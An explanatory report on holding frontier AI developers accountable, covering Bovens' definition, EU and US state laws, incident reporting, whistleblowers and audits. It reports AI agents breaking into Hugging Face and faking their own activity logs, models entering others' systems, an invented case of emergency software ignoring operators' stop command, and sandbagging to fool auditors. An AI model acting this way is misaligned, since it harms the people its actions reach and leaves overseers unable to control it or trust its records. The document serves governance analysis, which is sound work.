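# How AI Developers Are Held Accountable: Oversight, Evidence and Enforcement

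## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

An AI developer is a company that trains or builds artificial intelligence models. It is accountable when it must explain its conduct to an outside body that can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences on the company. This body, which scholars of government call a forum, may be a regulator, a court, a state's attorney general or an independent auditor.

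Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, at first set their own rules. Each drew up a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, and chose how much of it to publish. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have passed laws that turn parts of this practice into duties. Pressure for such laws grew in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later, OpenAI asked California to toughen a safety law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). But passing a law does not by itself hold developers to account, and explaining why requires a fairly exact definition of accountability.

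### The definition and its rivals

The definition above follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who wrote with EU officials in mind. The paper lists seven elements, all of which a relationship must have to count as accountability: there is an actor and a forum, the actor is under an obligation, the obligation is to explain and justify, the explanation concerns the actor's own conduct, the forum can ask questions, it can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A press release does not qualify because it is not addressed to a particular forum. An account that a company gives only when it suits the company does not qualify because the company is not obliged to give it. Consulting the public before a decision does not qualify either, because accountability in this sense concerns what the actor has already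 done.

Theorists disagree about the last element. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is merely passing on information. But he prefers the wider word "consequences", partly because an ombudsman often cannot fine anyone yet can still get people redress. The consequences also need not come from the forum that asked the questions. An audit office can expose waste, for example, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Similarly, an AI auditor who discovers a broken promise usually has no power to punish it, so the consequences depend largely on who reads the audit.

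Many writers use the word "accountability" more loosely. Bovens cites one who says it is present when public services are good, cheap and courteous. In EU data protection law, it means that a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the rules. For the political scientist Arthur Lupia, an agent is accountable to whoever can control it. Bovens objects that one can control people through orders and budgets without anyone explaining anything. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes from Johan Olsen a definition closer to an investigator's work: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the capability to sanction it.

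The large advantage of the narrow definition here is that it can be checked. It depends on whether an official could have questioned the company and what would have happened after a bad answer. Those are matters of fact, whereas calling a company "responsible" in some general way is a matter of taste.

*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) applies this definition to AI and adds three necessary conditions. The actor and the forum must recognise each other's authority. The actor must be open to interrogation. The scrutiny must limit the actor's power by letting the forum monitor and evaluate how the actor uses it. The paper's account of authority starts from delegation, in which citizens hand tasks to an official who then has to answer to them. This fits an AI company badly, since no citizen delegated the training of a model to it. Bovens has the better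 answer, which is that many forums, such as courts, never delegated anything to the people they judge. A private developer's obligation has to come from a statute or a contract. Where neither exists, the developer reports voluntarily and can stop.

Novelli and colleagues also separate four goals that policymakers pursue under the name of accountability. Compliance means binding the actor to legal and ethical standards. Report means recording conduct properly so that the actor can explain it. Oversight means examining the information and evaluating the conduct, and enforcement means deciding what consequences the actor must bear. Policymakers often stress one goal and presuppose the others or leave them to somebody else. Novelli and colleagues describe compliance by quoting a later article by Bovens on accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act fairly and openly. Bovens had set that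 sense aside in 2007 as too broad to test, so it seems safer to treat compliance as the source of the standards and to look for accountability in the other three goals.

### A chain of five steps

For accountability to work in a particular case, five things have to happen in order:

1. A record of the developer's conduct exists.
2. A forum obtains the record.
3. The forum understands it.
4. The forum, or a court, establishes that the developer breached a duty.
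5. A consequence follows that changes how the developer behaves.

Bovens describes a shorter sequence of informing, debating and judging. The longer list splits "informing" into separate steps because much can go wrong at that stage with AI companies. The evidence of what a developer did is in experiment logs on its own computers, and only someone who knows how such experiments work can interpret them.

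Suppose a large AI developer has promised in its published safety framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Testing falls behind schedule, and the company launches a model on the planned date without the test. If this happened in New York in 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would require the company to comply with its own framework and to publish, with each new model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If accountability works, an official notices that the biology result is missing and asks why. The company's logs confirm that nobody ran the test, and the company has no good reason for skipping it. A court imposes a penalty, and the next time testing is late, the company delays the launch.

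If a company keeps no log of which tests it ran on which version, and publishes only a general statement that it assessed the model, an official who suspects that a test was never run has to prove it from the memories of the company's staff. A legal duty to keep the log would put the official in a much stronger position, because a missing log would itself be a breach.

Suppose instead that the log exists but the company never shares it. The official sees a summary that raises no concerns, has no reason to ask for more, and can't distinguish this company from one that ran the test.

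Or the official does get the log, which has several thousand entries. One is a biology test with nearly the right name, but the company ran it on an earlier version of the model. Someone who had done this kind of work would notice the version number, but the official doesn't and closes the file. In one respect this is worse than having no access, because the company can say that the authorities went through its records and found nothing wrong.

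Even an expert reader may be unable to establish a breach, because the company will argue that the release was a minor update covered by the earlier test. The RAISE Act requires a developer to describe in detail, in its framework, how it handles ten subjects, including how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The company therefore writes part of the standard it is judged by, and benefits if the wording is vague.

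Finally, little may change even if the attorney general wins. The Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million and applies it only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation is therefore less than 0.2% of that revenue. If the attorney general decides not to sue, nobody else can, because the Act creates no private right of action.

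In every version but the last, the public sees a model on sale and no penalty, which is also what it sees when a developer keeps all its promises. The absence of penalties is therefore weak evidence of good conduct. Because each step depends on the one before, the process can still fail often even if each step is fairly dependable. But Bovens points out that actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust in advance, so a developer that expects every step to work will probably run the test.

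### Why publishing is not enough, and neither is a conscience

Bovens treats transparency as at most a prerequisite for accountability, though people often use the words as synonyms, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. In the invented case, the company could publish its framework, its summary and even its raw logs without being accountable if no one had both the job of reading them and the power to act.

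The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the state laws, makes a reasonable case that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. One can accept this argument about what to demand of developers and still insist that somebody check what they publish. The New York law goes beyond requiring publication, since it also penalizes developers for false statements and for failing to follow their frameworks.

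Accountability can also exist without much transparency, because a forum can question a company about an incident that its customers never hear about. A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours, but the New York State Senate's text exempts these reports from public records requests. The public will get only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028.

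A person can also be morally responsible to their own conscience alone, but accountability requires someone else to ask the questions. Novelli and colleagues write, "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." The engineer who skipped the biology test may feel guilty for a year without ever being questioned about it. And a chief executive who joined the company after the launch may have to explain the missing test to a court despite having done nothing wrong. The law deliberately allows for this, for instance through strict liability, under which someone must answer for harm even if they were not at fault.

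### Who answers, and to whom

Several companies are often involved between the training of an AI model and its effect on a person. Suppose one company, the developer, trains a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and go into many products. A software firm, the downstream builder, uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer, the deployer, uses the tool to reject someone. Under EU law, the developer is the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the finished tool.

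When the tool turns out to discriminate, each of the three can blame the others. The cause may be the training data, a bug, the way the employer used the tool, or a mixture of these. Bovens, writing about government, calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. One remedy is to hold the organisation to account as a single actor and let it sort out the blame internally. New York does this by penalising the company. This settles who answers within a developer but not among several companies, and the RAISE Act leaves a large developer free to argue that some other person or factor caused the harm.

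The forums differ in what they can do:

- A regulator supervises continuously and can usually ask for information before anything has gone wrong. The main one for AI in Europe is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.
- An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and mostly acts by suing.
- A court applies detailed legal standards, which for Bovens makes legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, but it has to wait until someone brings a case.
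- An auditor examines a developer against stated criteria. Illinois has gone furthest here: its law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), obliges large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.
- The public, including journalists and interest groups, can embarrass a company. Bovens doubts whether such groups amount to full forums, as they often lack the means to pass judgement or impose sanctions.

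A developer that sells worldwide answers to several bodies at once, each with its own criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

### The main laws in December 2026

The state laws share much of their design. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act uses the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Illinois enacted its law in July, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the two stages in which the Illinois law's duties take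 effect. General consumer protection law also applies, because although it does not mention AI, it forbids any business to deceive its customers, including by advertising safety testing it did not do.

| Law | Who it covers | Who enforces it | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models; providers and deployers of AI systems, with the heaviest duties for high-risk uses | The AI Office for general-purpose models and for most systems that a model's own developer builds on it; national authorities for most other systems | In force 1 August 2024; first bans 2 February 2025; duties for new general-purpose models 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
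| California SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Attorney general | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
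| US consumer protection law (Federal Trade Commission Act and state equivalents) | Nearly all businesses, including AI developers and deployers | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices since 1938 |

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 California's governor had signed several more bills on chatbots and independent audits. Others were awaiting his decision.

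The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027; National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Legislators said they postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The regulation also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

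The postponement matters more to the rejected job applicant than any weakness in record-keeping or inspection. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind the maker of the ranking tool until December 2027, so the maker cannot breach them before then, however good the evidence. A system already on the market when the duties start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using a tool launched in November 2027 without the duties ever applying to it, provided its design does not change significantly.

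## Records, incident reports and whistleblowers

Outsiders can learn what an AI developer did without opening an investigation. The law may require the company to keep records and hand some over, or to report an accident, and sometimes an employee speaks out. In each case the information comes from people inside the company, who know far more than any official and often have reasons to keep quiet.

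### What developers must write down, and for how long

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records about a system from records that come from it. Records about a system, such as specifications, risk assessments and descriptions of training data, cover how people designed, tested and approved it. Records from a system, usually automatic logs, cover what it did once it was running.

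The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to build the system so that it can log events automatically. The maker must keep the documentation for ten years after launch. Whoever holds the logs, whether the maker or a deployer such as an employer, must keep them for at least six months.

This gap could matter a great deal to a rejected job applicant. If she learns after eight months that a ranking tool may have discriminated against her, the ten-year file will show how the maker meant the tool to rank people, but the log of how it ranked her may have been lawfully deleted. The Act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so an authority could argue that six months is too short for hiring. But data protection law favours shorter retention, because companies may keep personal data only as long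 as they need it.

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The details are in the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers have been able to sign since 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories keep model documentation and safety records for ten years after a model's release, and material on serious incidents for at least five.

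California requires much less. SB 53 contains no general duty to keep test logs. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years, but that version contains only what the developer chose to write. A state official investigating a skipped biology test might therefore find a safety framework but no test log.

Logs can also be false. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an investigation by the research group METR found that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the July attack on Hugging Face. None of the retention periods prevents this. To guard against it, the company would need a copy of the log that its agents cannot write to.

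### How a framework becomes a legal yardstick

Until 2026, no US law required a developer to have a safety framework, and a company that ignored its own framework was subject only to general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. As National Law Review explains, the framework must cover subjects such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and governs its internal use of them. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which also applies to false and misleading statements.

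If a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, California's attorney general can now hold it to that promise. The state has to show only that the company released a model without the test. It does not have to show that the test was necessary, that anyone was harmed, or what a careful developer would have done, all of which would require experts and probably years of argument.

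The disadvantage, as in New York, is that the company writes its own standard, so a developer that promises little can easily comply. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

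In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, saying that OpenAI had broken it by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The model had crossed the high-risk threshold, and the Midas Project saw no sign that the safeguards were in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The Midas Project could not have checked the release against OpenAI's commitments without the published framework, but the dispute also gives developers a reason to word future frameworks more vaguely.

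The EU Code reduces this problem a little. Signatories send the AI Office their full framework and, for each model, a report on how they applied it, so officials can compare the two before anyone complains. The public may see only summaries. In November 2026 the Governor of California released recommendations for a more direct remedy, under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

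### What developers must report, and when

Incident reporting rules differ mostly in what counts as an incident. The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. The three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

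| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (once the high-risk duties apply, from December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority where the incident happened | No general duty |
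| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | The same kinds of harm, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty |
| California SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
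| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only anonymised yearly totals, from 2028 |

An invented case shows how these rules work together. In March 2028, an emergency call centre in Lyon uses new software to rank calls by urgency. The software runs on a model from a large Californian developer that has signed the Code. One night the software starts closing the calls it ranks lowest, which nobody told it to do. For twenty minutes it ignores the operators' command to stop, and a man having a heart attack dies waiting for help.

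The AI Act lists software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk, so the firm that built it must report the death to the French authorities within ten days. The model's developer must report separately to the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved. It may learn this late because the software firm and the call centre hold the logs.

In California and New York, the developer must report the death only if it resulted from a "loss of control" of its model. The developer has to make that judgment, and SB 53 leaves the phrase undefined. If there was a loss of control, the developer must tell California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. If it concludes that the software firm's code had an ordinary bug, it tells neither state.

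Now suppose an operator notices the closed call, and the ambulance arrives in time. The software has behaved the same way, but without a death or serious harm the European duties probably don't apply, and neither do the American ones unless the model deceived its developer, so the authorities may not hear about the fault until it has killed someone. Of the four sets of rules, the Code comes closest to covering near misses, since a serious cybersecurity breach counts even without injuries. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify if the Code covers the model responsible.

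### What developers reported to California in 2026

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force, so 2026 was its first test. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

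The public cannot request these reports under California's public records law, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. The publicly known incidents from 2026 are therefore mainly ones that developers did not have to report. The most important is the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state assembly committee on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The same was true of the later disclosures that models from Anthropic and Meta had entered other organisations' systems, and of an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

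Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, had already worked through the definition and found it unclear whether the incident qualified. Three of the four triggers require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth, deception, has several parts, all of which must be present. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve their task. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but the attack happened during a test meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. The hardest part to satisfy was the requirement that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the break-in caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of mass casualties.

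Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident meets such conditions until someone has investigated it, and that the report is supposed to start the investigation. This seems right, since an official cannot find out whether a model deceived its developer without first hearing about the incident. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a security failure. The reports could stay short, and the narrow definition could be kept for more burdensome disclosures.

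A spokesperson for Cal OES defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to capture every security breach at an AI company. This argument is fair for routine data breaches but weaker when a developer's own model carries out the attack. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, the law missed some of the year's most useful evidence, which became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. The governor's November recommendations include expanding incident reporting.

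At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Cal OES received no reports, outsiders could not tell from that alone whether developers had nothing to report or were ignoring the law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to report to Cal OES even without an accident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This could give the state some warning about unreleased models like the one involved in the July attack. But the wording covers assessments a company has made, so a company that makes none has nothing to summarise, unless its framework commits it to making them.

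### Who may speak, and to whom

If a company decides that an incident falls below the threshold, an employee may be the only person who can tell an official otherwise. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report concerns, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting. It protects those employees if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The law does not protect employees for going to the press. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

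The main weakness of the whistleblower protections in California's AI law is how few people they cover. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team qualifies, but an engineer on another team who happens to see agents leaving messages for each other probably does not, and neither does a contractor.

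California's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. But an employee may be worried about a danger that breaks no law, as may have happened in the summer of 2026. If Cal OES was right that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, an engineer outside the safety team who reported it would have had to identify another law the company might have broken to be protected.

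The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through their work. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can go straight to an authority without telling their employer first, but they can go to the press only in limited cases, for instance when an authority has failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool that lets people anonymously report suspected breaches in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in San Francisco on Californian contracts. They can use the tool, but the directive is unlikely to get them their jobs back if they are fired for reporting.

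Confidentiality agreements can silence people whom the law would protect. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI, in its exit papers, threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Such a clause can work even if no court would enforce it, since few people will risk most of their savings to challenge it. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, and under the EU directive nobody can sign away the right to report. Neither rule helps employees much if they don't know about it. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but this requirement doesn't extend to other staff.

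### What happens to these duties when AI fails

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether there is evidence that companies meet their monitoring and reporting duties when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480. A program then searched the incident reports for keywords suggesting that a company had met its duties under the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) or a voluntary US risk management framework.

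The main figure is that 77.1% of incidents lacked evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on the market. Among incidents serious enough to need a report under Article 73, 82.9% had no evidence of one. Somebody withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of all incidents, though mostly in reaction to harm.

These figures do not measure how often companies broke the law. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no company in the sample can have breached Article 72. The program also read mostly public accounts, and a journalist writing about a faulty hiring tool has little reason to mention its maker's monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that their coding does not replace a legal judgement. Their most informative result may be that, for 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied, the public evidence was too thin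 to classify the company's conduct as compliant or not.

The paper puts most weight on comparing incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring with incidents that outsiders found. Of the 24 that companies detected, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 is a small number and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that the program used how an incident came to light as one of its two signs of compliance with Article 72, the other being keywords about monitoring. Incidents that companies detected themselves were therefore bound to score better, so the gap is weak evidence that monitoring improves anything else.

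The finding that outsiders brought 95% of the incidents to light is more useful, though it is also biased, because a public database rarely includes faults that a company found and fixed quietly. The figure therefore can't show how often companies catch their own failures. It does suggest that the public usually learns of failures from journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases.

### How keeping records changes what people do

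Chappidi and colleagues argue that more record-keeping has side effects, because a company has to rearrange its work to make it recordable. They call this accountability capture, adapting an idea from Philip Agre, who studied how computers came to track people's work in the 1990s. In Agre's account, an organisation breaks an activity into units, sets rules for how the units fit together, gets people to work in that form, installs the means to record it, and then analyses the results. People adjust to the recording as it develops.

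The argument would apply to a developer's safety tests roughly as follows. To log its tests, the company must first decide what counts as a test. It tells researchers to register each one and installs software that saves the result. A researcher with a worrying hunch can then run a registered test, which leaves a permanent record, or look at the model informally without leaving one. The log may therefore include everything the company defines as a test but miss the most interesting work.

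Chappidi and colleagues used an online platform to recruit and survey 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Most (87%) said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 58% said that record-keeping had changed their organisation. Most of those 58% thought the change was for the better. One respondent said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

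Some of this resistance has an understandable cause. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisation also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". An engineer who expects a safety log to come up at her performance review will be more careful about what she writes in it. A company could prevent some of this by keeping safety records out of personnel decisions. A log that preserves every earlier version would also expose changes made around an audit.

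The survey relies on respondents' own accounts of their workplaces, and most had no more than five years' experience. They worked in fields such as commerce and finance, so the results don't measure how often staff at frontier developers evade record-keeping. The results are still a reason to doubt that a log includes everything just because it looks complete.

### Do reporting duties teach companies not to look?

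The same worry applies to incident reports. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. A company that monitors its agents closely will discover more incidents, file more reports and attract more questions than one that barely monitors them. If a report can also lead to a penalty, developers have a reason to monitor less.

Arnold and Llerena accept a version of this objection. If a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, a company has an incentive to do it badly or skip it. They propose minimum requirements for the assessment. They also favour regular reports that are due whether or not the company has found anything, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that no company is worse off for having looked for problems. SB 53's quarterly summaries only partly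 address this incentive, because the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessments behind them. Other remedies would reduce penalties for companies that report themselves, or separate safety investigations from punishment.

The objection also assumes that companies look for problems mainly because the law requires it. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 74% of respondents said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 31% said it did so to comply with laws and regulations. A developer that stopped monitoring its agents would lose information it needs to build a product that works, such as whether its model writes faulty code. This reply is weaker for dangers that do not affect the product, because a company can sell a model without knowing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

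Abolishing the duty would not remove the incentive either. Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A duty that binds every company at least reduces this disadvantage, provided that someone checks whether the quiet companies are complying.

Choosing not to look for failures also works only until someone else notices them. Hugging Face detected the July break-in on its own systems and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. But a failure that stays inside the developer's own computers has no outside victim to report it. The objection is strong for those failures. A duty that begins only at discovery is not enough, so the law would have to require monitoring as well.

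## Audits and testing by outsiders

An outside auditor can look for failures that a developer never looked for, or found but didn't disclose. Outside auditors have long checked company accounts, food and aircraft. In AI, though, the company being audited usually decides what the auditor may see, and sometimes pays for the audit.

In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine their colleagues' work. In a second-party audit, the examiner does business with the company, as when a hospital tests a model before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the company. Writers disagree about how to classify a firm that the developer hires, and some call it second-party because of the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for auditing the leading developers, counts such a firm as third-party as long as the firm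 has no financial stake in the developer and does not rely on the developer for much of its income.

A developer's internal team usually sees the most, but it works for the people who want to launch on time. Customers have a strong incentive to find faults that would hurt their own business, but much less incentive to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Third-party audits matter most for risks of that kind, which fall on people who are not the developer's customers.

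### How an audit proceeds

An auditor visiting the invented developer that skipped its biology test would first need criteria for what the company should have done. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for frontier AI, so auditors have to draw on laws, technical standards and the company's own commitments. A promise to test every new model before launch is a good criterion because the auditor can answer yes or no, whereas judging a promise to manage biological risk "appropriately" would be largely a matter of opinion. Because a company can promise very little, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also compare it with good industry practice.

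Next, the developer and the evaluator agree on access, usually in a confidential, one-off contract. The developer can influence what the evaluator tests, when, and what the evaluator may publish. If the contract covers only the released model, the evaluator can't examine the earlier version the company tested. The AI Evaluator Forum, a new standards group, has drawn up baseline terms for these contracts. Under its first standard, AEF-1, evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, and their pay does not depend on the results.

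The auditor then reads the log, repeats a sample of the tests in it, and checks that the model version in the log is the one customers use. Before testing, a careful auditor writes down what result would count as a failure, to avoid changing the standard after seeing the results. The developer must not train the model on the test questions, because it could then pass without being any safer.

The company has a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final. The report sets out what the auditor examined, what the company withheld, what the auditor concluded and how confident the auditor is. Brundage and colleagues would give the board the full text and the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

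Nobody has to act on the result of a voluntary audit. If an auditor reported that a developer had skipped a biology test, for example, the developer could keep selling the model. To prevent this, a law would have to name someone who must respond, for instance by requiring the company to fix the fault or justify itself to a regulator by a set date.

### What each kind of access can settle

Black-box access lets an auditor send the model questions and read the answers. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Gray-box access falls between the two. Documentary access covers the company's records, such as test logs, risk assessments and notes of who approved a launch. Auditors often combine it with staff interviews.

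A developer might claim that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and that it confirmed this before launch. If black-box queries produce a working recipe, the first part of the claim is false. If they do not, the auditor learns much less. The model may lack the information, or it may have it but refuse to give it. In the second case, a cleverer question might still extract the answer, and so might a thief who stole the weights and removed the safeguards. A filter outside the model may also have blocked the reply, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

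With deeper access, an auditor can better tell these cases apart by switching off the filter, querying a version that never learned to refuse, briefly retraining the model to see whether the ability emerges, or examining its internal activity for signs of sandbagging. Even if none of these methods reveals the ability, the model may still have it.

Even full access to a model's weights cannot show an auditor who ran which test, or when. For that, the auditor needs the dated log, the release checklist and a conversation with the people who signed it. Accountability concerns what the company did, and an internal log may be better evidence of that than white-box access to the model.

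Documents can also be false, like the logs that OpenAI's agents partly faked in July. An auditor who can read the logs and rerun some of the tests is much harder to mislead.

The auditor also has to know which system to examine. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, and Brundage and colleagues warn that even accurate findings about the flagship model can mislead people about the company. Even a thorough audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 would probably have missed the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Findings also become outdated, since a developer can change a filter or give the model a new tool soon after the audit.

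Giving outsiders deep access to a model increases the risk of theft, because each person who can reach the model's weights is another route by which a thief could get them. Companies negotiating a merger handle a similar problem by letting a small "clean team" read confidential material in an isolated room. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent.

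### Grading audits of frontier developers

Readers of an audit report need to know whether the auditor spent three weeks sending queries or two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels and give rough cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

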